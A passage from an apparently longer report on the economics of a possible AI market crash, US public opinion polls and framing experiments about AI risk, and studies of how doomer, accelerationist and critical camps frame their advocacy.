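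Some people would gain from a crash. Anyone saving for a distant retirement could buy shares more cheaply. Other industries might find it easier to borrow and hire, which is why Ron Hetrick, a labour economist interviewed by the Bulletin, would like the bubble to burst soon. He thinks three years of heavy spending on AI have left too little for everything else.

Buyers of computing power might gain the most. A reader commenting on *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (Remmelt, 2025) pointed out that AI companies can cut research spending quickly, whereas a data centre needs years of use to pay for itself. A slowdown would therefore leave too many data centres competing for customers. This would hurt their owners, while AI companies that rent computing power could roughly break even. University laboratories and small firms could also afford more computing power than before.

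It is less clear how much newcomers would benefit. The Bulletin quotes Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton, who doubts that cheap three-year-old chips would let them challenge the giants, since the giants could still afford the newest ones. But a hospital could still use the older chips to run an AI model, since it doesn't need to compete with Google.

With this many possible winners, a market crash would almost certainly not be lose-lose in the strict sense. It could easily be negative-sum, though, and a deep recession could leave even the bargain hunters worse off if they lost their jobs before they could buy.

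### Debt and the European Central Bank's warning

Debt makes a fall in share prices much more likely to cause job losses. Someone whose shares halve in value is poorer but owes nothing. A company that borrowed to build a data centre has to repay the loan whatever the data centre earns, and if it can't, its lenders lose money and may stop lending to others.

AI companies are borrowing more and more. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, two days before the end of the Nasdaq's worst week, warns that AI share prices depend on very ambitious earnings expectations. The review, from which Croucher takes several figures, cites forecasts that put total capital spending by America's biggest technology firms at about $5.5 trillion by 2030. Most of the giant cloud companies had negative free cash flow this year, meaning they spent more on things like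 data centres than their businesses brought in. They used to pay for expansion out of profits, but now they increasingly need lenders.

Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, a Swedish report on the review, adds that these companies issued more than $200 billion of bonds in the United States in 2026. The ECB also estimates that by the middle of the year the big technology companies had over $4 trillion in off-balance-sheet commitments, which are promises to pay that don't count as debt in a company's accounts. These commitments were much larger than the companies' recorded debts.

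Many of these debts will last longer than the chips they pay for. A company that borrows 100 to buy chips and repays 10 a year will still owe 60 if the chips become obsolete after four years. It will then have to borrow again to replace them.

The bank also worries about circular financing, in which suppliers fund their own customers. If Nvidia invests money in a company that spends it on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia's sales rise by that amount although no outside customer has spent anything. NHPR reports that Nvidia owns shares in Anthropic and CoreWeave, both part of this financing network, and that people on Wall Street fear a chain reaction if one or two companies get into trouble.

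Even so, the central bank does not call AI a bubble, and it accepts that the cloud companies' earnings have broadly kept up with expectations so far. It considers the euro area's banks well placed to absorb a shock, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil*. It is more concerned about investment funds and other lenders, which have weaker safeguards. The banks' position makes a repeat of 2008, when banks themselves were failing, less likely in Europe, but serious losses are still possible elsewhere.

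### Railways, telecoms and dot-coms

In *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* (1978), the economist Charles Kindleberger described a pattern he found across centuries of financial history. A real change, such as a new technology, gives investors good reason to be excited, but they get too excited and borrow to invest more. When prices fall, the debts remain. *What if an AI bubble bursts*, a newsletter article by Planet Money, NPR's economics team, concludes from this pattern that a technology can be revolutionary and still ruin the people who finance it.

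Railways transformed the American economy, but the collapse of the railway boom set off the Panic of 1873, and the hard times that followed fed a populist revolt and the country's first major crackdown on immigration. The dot-com crash of 2000 led to only a mild recession. Planet Money attributes much of the difference to debt, which played a smaller part in the dot-com boom.

Equipment can remain useful after a crash, as it did after the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Companies spent heavily on networks, and many went bankrupt. But demand eventually caught up, and newcomers bought the fibre-optic cables cheaply and used them for decades. This was a fairly good outcome for the public, and investors paid for most of it.

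A long AI slump would leave much less behind than the telecoms crash did, because AI chips lose most of their value within a few years, though the buildings and long-distance power lines would last longer. On debt, AI falls somewhere between these precedents. The largest companies are far more profitable than most dot-coms were, but they are borrowing heavily and have tied themselves to weaker firms such as CoreWeave. If investors keep losing faith before companies have borrowed the trillions they plan to, the crash should do less damage than the same crash would in 2030.

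Croucher makes a related argument in favour of the sell-off. More expensive financing could force companies to build only the data centres they have customers for, so fewer would sit idle later. This helps only if the sell-off stops early enough, because once borrowers start to default, financially sound companies also have trouble getting loans.

### Recessions and automation

Planet Money's "double whammy" is the bottom left case in the table, in which investors lose their money and workers lose their jobs. The scenario is based on research suggesting that companies automate in bursts, mostly around recessions.

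The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu tracked the share of Americans employed in jobs that were vulnerable to earlier waves of automation. The share fell between 1990 and 2017, and 88% of the fall came during recessions or in the months just before or after them, although those months made up less than half of the period.

This figure is striking, but it only shows when the jobs disappeared. The US had just three recessions in those years, one unusually severe. Companies cut some vulnerable jobs, such as those in factories, in any recession, with or without new machines. Automation may explain why the jobs didn't come back, but the timing alone can't prove it.

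Even if a recession only brings forward job losses that were coming anyway, it can make them much more painful. Suppose a technology will eventually replace 100 workers at a company. If the company cuts ten jobs a year for ten years, many of the workers might leave by retiring. If it dismisses all 100 during a recession, far fewer will be ready to retire, and the rest will be looking for work when few companies are hiring.

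An AI crash could speed up or slow down companies' efforts to replace staff with AI. Planet Money argues that fierce competition between AI companies could both destroy their profits and make their products cheaper for employers who want to replace staff. But a recession would leave employers with less money to invest in AI. That obstacle may be smaller than it was for factory robots, since a company can rent an AI model by the month. AI companies that have been selling below cost might have to raise their prices once investors stop covering the losses.

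The double whammy is therefore possible, and it is a better argument than the original dilemma because it doesn't depend on AI either failing completely or replacing everyone. The autumn of 2026 provides little evidence for or against it, because a double whammy requires a recession and there hasn't clearly been one.

### What a crash does to AI safety advocates

A market crash would also affect people trying to prevent the other kind of AI disaster. Many AI safety donors own shares in AI companies, so a crash could leave them with much less to give. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, September 2026) gives the example of Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant, and the next wave of such money depended on AI companies' stock market listings.

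This arrangement makes some sense because if AI advances quickly, the shares rise and donors have more money just when the danger is greatest. If AI stalls, they have less money but more time. The arrangement works less well when share prices fall for some other reason, such as higher interest rates, while the technology keeps improving. It also gives donors a conflict of interest, since a law that slowed AI companies would make the donors poorer.

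A crash could also damage the credibility of people working on AI policy. In *Bubble Politics*, written soon after the release of GPT-5, Leicht argues that they earned their reputations by correctly predicting that AI would advance faster than others expected. If politicians conclude that a bubble has burst, they may stop listening, even if AI keeps progressing. Leicht thinks progress would continue, because companies have already committed most of the money for the next few years of computing power. He also expects populists to gain, since they could dismiss all serious claims about AI as hype. He advises advocates who have made bold predictions to keep quiet for a while, because explaining that they never said the bubble wouldn't burst would only remind people of their predictions.

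Remmelt, an activist who wants to restrict AI companies, sees a crash as an opportunity. In April 2025 he predicted that it would leave the companies short of money and their executives distracted, while journalists and the public turned against them. He agrees with Leicht that people would ridicule warnings about powerful AI. He therefore wants a broader movement that includes artists, environmentalists and privacy campaigners, whose objections to AI don't depend on how powerful it becomes. One reader replied that a dramatic collapse was unlikely, because larger companies would buy the failing ones and people would keep using AI.

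Events since November don't fit either forecast neatly. Funding hasn't collapsed, but most of the expected money hasn't arrived yet. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring. If the price halved before then, the founders' pledge would still be worth $56 billion. By comparison, Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety, has given a little over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014, according to América TeVé's *El debut bursátil récord de Anthropic impulsa una ola filantrópica*. A crash could therefore leave advocates with much less money than they had hoped for, but still more than they have ever had. That assumes the founders choose to fund AI safety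 rather than other causes, such as global health or animal welfare.

There is little sign yet of the loss of credibility that Leicht feared. Investors' doubts in November were mainly about debt, interest rates and profits. Even Croucher, who welcomes the sell-off, thinks the technology can thrive while its investors lose money. Advocates can also now cite the Hugging Face break-in, which is evidence they lacked when Leicht was writing and doesn't depend on Nvidia's share price.

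Remmelt expected a crash to weaken the companies and so make restrictions possible. In November the political pressure came first, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress after promising tougher AI rules and fewer data centres. Investors sold AI shares partly for that reason. Leicht had described something similar, in which falling political support would frighten investors, whose selling would reduce that support further.

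The companies also still have some allies. President Trump personally intervened to keep Huang in charge of Nvidia when his job was in danger, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble*. Meanwhile, Anthropic, the company most closely associated with warnings about AI, was doing better than its main rival. If that continues, a shake-out among AI companies could leave the survivors with more money and more influence over the rules than before.

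## Polls and experiments: what the framings do to public opinion

Some Americans voted for tougher AI rules in November 2026, and the public as a whole worries about AI much more than it looks forward to it. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five US surveys with quite different questions and found more negative than positive answers in every one. He used only surveys that recruit people at random, because polls that anyone can sign up for can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

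Polls like these show how people feel about AI. Finding out whether doomers or optimists made them feel that way takes an experiment.

### People in the middle

In June 2026 Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026) report the answers in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports how people chose between more harm, more good and equal amounts of each. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* covers the effect people expect AI to have on the United States over the next decade.

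Other pollsters offered no middle answer. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked people whether AI would do more good or more harm in their daily lives. In an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, Ipsos asked whether AI is good or bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| Survey | Negative | Neither | Positive | Negative answers per positive one |
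|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, in McClain and Park | 52% | 37% | 9% | 5.8 |
| Gallup | 39% | 52% | 9% | 4.3 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 42% | 41% | 17% | 2.5 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 55% | 11% | 34% | 1.6 |
| Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | 57% | 1% | 42% | 1.4 |

Roser is right about the direction, but the size of the lead depends heavily on whether a poll offers a middle answer. Gallup and Ipsos both asked about society. In Gallup's poll, 52% said AI does equal harm and good, an answer Ipsos didn't offer. If the same people had answered both polls without changing their minds, about 33 of those 52 points would have gone to "good" and 18 to "bad". The middle group would then favour AI by nearly two to one, which can't be inferred from the 9% in Gallup's results. Gallup asked in May and Ipsos in October, after the Hugging Face break-in, so some people probably had changed their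 minds. If they had mostly become more negative, the middle group in May was even friendlier to AI than this comparison suggests.

A middle answer also doesn't mean someone expects a neutral outcome. A person who tells Pew they are equally concerned and excited may expect AI to cure their cancer and take their job. In the same survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and only 10% thought it would make little difference to the number. In Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, a poll from early March 2026, 87% of voters thought AI would change the way we live a lot or somewhat in the next few years, and 12% expected little or no change.

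Many people choose "no difference" when a poll offers it as an answer. In April 2026, 43% of voters said AI makes no difference to their personal lives, and 30% said the same about the economy, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) reports that in an Economist/YouGov poll two months earlier, which offered a different middle answer, 24% expected the effects on the economy to be equally positive and negative. As in the AI Impacts survey of researchers, both groups might count as neutral, so a pollster who wanted to count everyone expecting a neutral outcome would have to offer both answers.

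People also separate their own prospects from everyone else's. Half of those in the Ipsos poll thought AI was good for them personally, while 57% thought it was bad for society, so at least 7% must have thought both. In the payoff table's terms, they expect to be A and expect B to lose. Many others expect the gains to go to people richer than themselves. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a December 2025 poll, found that 44% of voters thought AI would increase income inequality over the next five years and 20% thought it would reduce it.

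### Fear of extinction

How many Americans share the doomers' fear depends even more on the wording. In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, and concludes that 73% believe there is such a risk. This slightly overstates the result, because the pollsters described the danger and asked only how people felt about it. A month later, when Ipsos asked how large various risks were, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

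The poll didn't define "high", so the 33% figure can't be read as a P(doom). Many people would call a 5% chance of extinction high, even though a 5% chance of rain is low. AI researchers' median estimate for the chance of extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2023, so some of the 33% may agree with the typical expert about the odds.

In the Ipsos poll, most people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%) and leaving people unable to make their own decisions without it (62%). The last risk is much closer to the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe than to a sudden takeover, and nearly twice as many people worry about it as about extinction.

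Fox's March poll, which used yet another wording, found that 52% of voters were extremely or very concerned that AI will eventually take control of humans, and 47% were not. The phrase "take control" describes AI as acting the way a person would. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that active verbs can encourage people to treat an AI system as if it had intentions, though they don't go as far as calling grammar a cause. A question about companies losing control of their AI systems might get different answers, even though it describes much the same event.

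The party pattern also reversed between the two polls. In March, 58% of Republicans and 63% of very conservative voters worried about AI taking control, both above the average for all voters. In October, 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 40% of Democrats. Conservatives may find "control" more alarming than "extinction", or Republicans may have changed their minds after President Trump called warnings about AI a hoax. Both the wording and the political situation changed between March and October, so the polls cannot show how much either mattered.

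### Racing China and slowing down

Many Americans want to slow AI down and also stay ahead of China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found both views in a single YouGov survey in September. Very few respondents wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States must develop it faster than China does. But they wanted development to slow down, and more of them wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it.

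In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with countries like China.

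Polls also differ on how important Americans think it is to win the AI race. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% consider it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reported a majority. Politicians on either side of the question can therefore find a poll to cite. Those who favour racing can also cite Fox's April poll, in which competitiveness with other countries was the only area where more voters thought AI helps (38%) than hurts (32%).

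When pollsters make people choose, however, most choose caution. In Fox's December poll, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach that manages the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes a survey of 2,702 registered voters by his polling firm, Change Research. A majority preferred stricter regulation even when told that the United States might lose its lead. The word "might" makes the choice easier, because voters can still hope for both strict rules and the lead.

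A voter can also consistently want both to stay ahead and to slow down if they see the race as a stag hunt, and so want America to hold back only if China does too. Both of these trade-off questions offered a choice between American caution and American speed, but not a joint slowdown, which would best fit the combination of views CBS found.

### What polls can't explain

In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and in May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement putting the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The doomers' framing may have frightened people, or they may have tried a chatbot and worried about their jobs. Pew has also simplified its question since 2021, when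 it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs".

The total has held steady since 2023, but concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. Both groups lived through the same debate about extinction, so that debate can't easily explain why they moved in opposite directions. Worry about jobs might explain the rise among young adults. The share of them who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by 12 percentage points in two years, compared with three points among those aged 50 to 64. But this is a guess from the pattern, and it doesn't explain why concern fell in the older group.

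In Gallup's polls, the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. A campaign that began in 2025 could cite that eight-point rise as evidence that it worked, but it would find almost no change in Pew's figures.

Comparing people within one poll has a similar problem. CBS found that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about it in other ways. That expectation may be a cause of their wider pessimism or a result of it. Likewise, people who read about extinction may have been worried already, as with the experts in Field's survey.

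Concern about AI is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed than in the United States, according to Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*. Corvino and Li (2024), in *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, asked 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities whether AI will do more good than harm for society, and 80% agreed. Students at China's two best universities can expect to do well out of AI, and they answered in April 2024, before the incidents that alarmed Americans in 2026, so their optimism may not be due to a more hopeful national conversation.

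An experiment avoids these problems by randomly assigning people to see different messages. Each group then has roughly the same mix of worried and cheerful people, so any difference between the groups' answers probably comes from the messages.

### Whether extinction is a distraction

Researchers have argued most about the doomers' framing. Many critics claim that talk of extinction distracts the public from the harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and faked pornography. *Nature* made this case in a June 2023 editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to such critics, quotes the headline.

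In Britain, a House of Lords committee likewise warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes this warning but argues instead that when rich countries treat extinction as the most important risk, they draw investment into the digital economy and leave poorer countries to bear the costs. It also argues that the usual list of immediate harms fits those countries badly.

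In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument with two premises. The first is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that anything with these effects distracts from present harms.

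Swoboda and colleagues check whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the fear. Executives do have a lot of influence, but so did tobacco and energy executives, who usually played risks down. When Google's image generator produced biased pictures, the company's chief executive called them unacceptable and Google took the feature offline, rather than steering the debate to superintelligence. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

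These replies are reasonable, though some rely on a few convenient examples. ChatGPT could have caused most of the boom while talk of godlike machines added to it. Newsom's veto shows that fear of catastrophe did not produce a law in one case, but legislators had already spent time on the bill that they could have spent on something else. The reconstruction also makes the critics' view easier to refute than it needs to be. Its first premise fails if any one of the four effects is missing, but a critic could say that a single effect is enough to distract people.

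Swoboda and colleagues' better objection is to the second premise, which treats attention as zero-sum. Suppose a newspaper runs ten stories a month on AI, all about present harms, then decides to run four on extinction as well. If it still has room for only ten, present harms lose four stories. But if readers' new interest in AI leads the editor to run 16, present harms get 12, two more than before. Swoboda and colleagues think the second case is closer to what happened, citing evidence that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while concern about extinction spread. They concede there can be real trade-offs. For example, cleaning biased material out of training data might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

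One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development. That is a reason to check their examples, but it doesn't affect the logic of their argument.

### Ten thousand people and five headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether such narratives distract the public. Its three online experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

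Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing each kind of outcome. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each was within ten years and how much it would matter if it happened.

The headlines about extinction modestly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The average would rise by 0.28 if 28 of every 100 people raised their rating by one point and the rest didn't change theirs.

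Ratings of present harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by 0.12 in the third, though they should have fallen if headlines about extinction distracted people from those harms. The 0.12 rise was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold, 69 tests would produce three or four false positives even if the headlines had no effect on anybody.

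In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. After the correction, this narrowly missed the significance threshold. In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher instead. Judging by the reported figures, that estimate has a margin of error of almost 0.3 points either way, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4. Hoes and Gilardi are right that they found no consistent distraction, but their results don't rule out a small one.

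People remained more worried about present harms whatever they had read, which fits the Ipsos results. Oddly, they rated the impact of an existential catastrophe, if it happened, about as high as that of present harms. They may not have been thinking of everyone dying, or the scale may have been too short, since someone who gives widespread job losses a 9 can go only one point higher for extinction. Either way, we can learn little from the ratings about how much worse people think extinction would be.

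*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, concludes from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That is too strong, because critics such as *Nature*'s editors are worried about institutions as well as individuals. A reader who learns about extinction risk can still worry about bias, but a regulator that assigns four of its ten staff to superintelligence has only six left for everything else. Editors, research funders and parliaments face the same limit, and ratings from the public don't measure how they respond to it.

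Asking people to rate a problem also reminds them of it. Someone who has read only articles about extinction for a month might rate biased hiring software as a serious problem when a researcher mentions it, but otherwise never think about it. Letting people name the dangers of AI in their own words, or choose what to read next, would test the critics' claim more directly.

### Nationalist and peaceful messages

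GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an early test of the race framing, which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran in a survey of 2,000 Americans. GovAI, then a research group in Oxford, published the survey in 2019. Zhang and Dafoe told every respondent that leading analysts believe an AI arms race between the United States and China is beginning. Three of the four groups of respondents then read a short news article.

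One article argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, and quoted a senior national security official. Another quoted Elon Musk warning that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The last gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who wanted AI to serve all of humanity. Participants then said how far they agreed that America should invest more in military AI, even at the risk of a worse arms race. They also rated a proposal to work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

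The Musk article clearly reduced support for military investment but did not clearly increase support for cooperation. Zhang and Dafoe put the reduction at 27% without explaining what it is a percentage of, and they call it slight in GovAI's *Executive summary*. The nationalist article and the appeal to common humanity had no clear effect on either opinion.

It is unclear why one warning of catastrophic war worked and the other didn't. The articles differed in their emphasis and in the person they quoted, and either difference could be responsible. The nationalist article may also have failed because everyone, including the control group, had just read that a race was beginning, and people who would respond to that idea may have responded already. Zhang and Dafoe's experiment therefore compared more talk of a race with less, and doesn't show how hearing about a race for the first time affects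 people.

In the control group, support for investing in military AI had hardly any relationship to views on cooperation. GovAI's *Appendix C* gives a correlation of −0.06, where −1 would mean that the two views were perfectly opposed. Among readers of the Musk article it was −0.12, which is still very weak. If people saw the contest as zero-sum, those who wanted to invest should have opposed cooperation. So Americans did not treat competing with China and cooperating with it as opposites, much as those in the 2026 CBS poll wanted both to slow down and to stay ahead.

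Zhang and Dafoe also came close to testing the gradualist framing in the same survey. They asked whether automation and AI would create or destroy jobs, and randomly varied the period among 10, 20 and 50 years. The answers didn't differ detectably between periods. This suggests that people are about as gloomy when they hear "job losses in 50 years" as when they hear "in ten", perhaps because they don't think much about dates when they answer. About a quarter of respondents had no opinion. A longer timetable alone may not reassure the public, though changing a single phrase is a much weaker message than an argument about why institutions would have time to adapt.

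### Lasting effects and action

Each team measured opinions in the same survey that presented the messages, so the results show only what a message can do within a few minutes. A quarter-point shift could fade by the next morning, or grow if the person started noticing similar stories. Zhang and Dafoe suggested trying op-eds or videos instead of short articles, citing Coppock and colleagues, who found that newspaper op-eds can have lasting effects on opinion.

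People outside an experiment also hear several framings at once. Someone may read about extinction and a new cancer drug on the same day, and the two could cancel out or leave the person more confused. Hoes and Gilardi gave each group only one kind of headline, and neither they nor Zhang and Dafoe included an article making the gradualist case. Field's reading test on experts, which found no detectable change, didn't include one either. These experiments therefore don't show whether a moderate message would win more support for regulation than a frightening one.

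A framing's effect may depend on who delivers it. In Gallup's survey, only 27% of Americans trusted businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly, and among adults under 30 the figure had fallen from 30% to 20% in a year. An AI company that promises abundance has to overcome that distrust. One that warns of catastrophe might sound more credible because it seems to be speaking against its own interest, or less credible if people suspect it of advertising how powerful its product is. A test of this would give people identical words and change only the speaker, which the Musk and Hawking articles did not do.

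Even strong opinions don't always change what people do. McClain and Park point out that adults under 30 are the age group most likely to think AI will be bad for society and for themselves, yet most of them use chatbots. They can do so without hypocrisy, because one person's refusal would barely affect the industry and might lead to lower marks or a lost job. Laws can solve that problem by applying to everyone, so voting and lobbying are better signs of conviction than giving up a chatbot.

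Public support for such laws is already broad. In the Annenberg survey, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. A campaign with that much support gains more from getting people who already agree to act than from converting others. Hoes and Gilardi included a petition for responsible AI development in their study, but their article concentrates on beliefs. Signing a petition during a paid online survey also takes a few seconds, far less than the evening needed to attend a town meeting about a data centre.

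## Text studies and campaign histories: how the framings shape advocacy

People who campaign about AI leave a large record of manifestos, testimony, advertisements and interviews. Several research teams have used it to work out how the camps describe AI and what they want done. It is harder to find out whether these descriptions changed anything, because that also depends on what companies, governments and voters did.

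### What advocates write and say

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each of three camps. *The Problem*, by Yudkowsky and Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), represents people who fear extinction. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* represents accelerationists, and the research philosophy of DAIR, an institute that Timnit Gebru founded, represents critics of AI's present harms. Oldenburg and Papyshev examined each text for its vision of a desirable future, its predicted winners and losers, the role it gives to science, and its view of how much anyone can change the outcome.

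Oldenburg and Papyshev find the same determinism in the MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR texts. Each text presents one future as practically certain unless people adopt its remedy, which is a global "off switch" for MIRI, free markets for Andreessen and grassroots resistance for DAIR. The futures the three want have little in common. MIRI mainly wants people to survive, Andreessen wants growth without limit, and DAIR wants technology that marginalised communities help to design and are free to refuse. They also differ on what technology will do. Andreessen believes it can solve any material problem, while MIRI fears that AI will take science out of human hands.

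Determinism seems too strong a word for this. A doctor who tells a patient "you will die without surgery" may be wrong, but isn't a fatalist. It would be worse if the doctor refused to discuss any other treatment, and the manifestos tend to sound like that. The comparison also leaves out the gradualists, whose main claim is that people can intervene at many points, so we can't conclude that everyone in the debate thinks this way.

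Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, used a much larger sample of about 300,000 words from the EU, the UK and the US. Much of it came from legislative committees, and he added social media comments to represent the public. He sorted the language using a list of 22 common frames, such as journeys, wars and buildings. Industry speakers consistently described a race, with talk of sprints and leading the pack. Civil servants described a journey, often without saying where it was going. Advocates and academics used the language of war, such as front lines and ticking bombs, but mixed it with many other metaphors.

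Stone argues that this mixture helps the industry. The race story is complete because it has a prize and a reason to hurry. The war story lacks an agreed enemy, since advocates can't agree whether it is a few executives, the companies or AI itself. He thinks the public therefore settles on a foreign power, which makes people want their own country's companies to win.

The theory is ingenious, but a sample of speech can't show what listeners concluded. Stone's best evidence that metaphors matter is a Stanford experiment on crime. About 500 people read the same statistics in reports that described crime either as a beast or as a virus. Readers of the beast version leaned towards police and prisons, and readers of the virus version towards social reform. Stone's study did not test race and war metaphors for AI in this way. Later polls also fit the theory badly, since most Americans chose caution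 when they had to choose between caution and beating China.

Different sides also use the same metaphors. One of Stone's examples of race language is Dario Amodei asking the US Senate for regular testing and audits as companies race to be first. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the AI "war".

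*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) studied arguments instead of metaphors, using the first 493 episodes of a podcast by Lex Fridman, a computer scientist who interviews many AI researchers and executives. Two language models separately broke down what each guest said about AI into conclusions and supporting premises, and a third merged the results. The models labelled every premise as a fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. Two people checked 200 of the resulting chains of argument, and neither had reservations about 196 of them.

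The researchers then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other guests, and had the models find the premises that conflicted. Of these conflicts, 40% were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about facts and only 11% about values. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

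Forecasts accounted for an even larger share of the conflicts in arguments about jobs, at nearly half. Arguments about AI companions seemed to depend more on values and definitions, such as whether a machine can offer genuine human connection, but there were too few of these arguments to be sure.

If this is right, evidence could still settle much of the dispute about extinction, because forecasts are easier to correct with evidence than values are. But the method could miss an important disagreement about how much risk to accept. Two guests may both call extinction unacceptable and still differ over whether a cure for cancer is worth a 2% risk of it. In Jones's growth model, people who agree about all the odds can make opposite choices because they weigh such trade-offs differently. Koçak and colleagues also studied what guests said in public, which may differ from their actual reasons for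 holding their views.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and three co-authors traced one framing, the race with China, from 2017 onwards through advertisements, white papers, lobbying documents and congressional hearings. One of the co-authors describes this history in a Transformer article, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2018, for instance, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technology such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square to win over the Chinese government. The history is built from examples, so it shows that companies found the argument useful but not how often they made other arguments.

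Text alone can't show influence. Suppose a company talks constantly about China, and a year later the government cuts regulation. The company's speeches may have persuaded officials, but those speeches would be the same if officials already wanted fewer rules, if the company's donations mattered more than its arguments, or if officials borrowed its language afterwards to defend their decision. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they don't explain how ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviewing the people involved. Ó hÉigeartaigh's team gets closer to an answer by also tracing who held which government job and when each policy appeared.

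### From framing to demand

Given a few more assumptions, each view leads fairly naturally to a demand. If a superintelligence could kill everyone before anybody could correct it, rules about how people use it would come too late. Governments would have to control whether anyone builds it, and they would need a treaty because one country's ban would not bind the others. If AI will cure diseases and the market will spread the benefits, most rules just delay treatment for patients. If AI's effects arrive slowly, institutions can adapt, so it makes sense to pay for audits, monitoring and better defences. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank, advised leaders who were considering an international AI agency to concentrate on more "evolutionary" problems instead.

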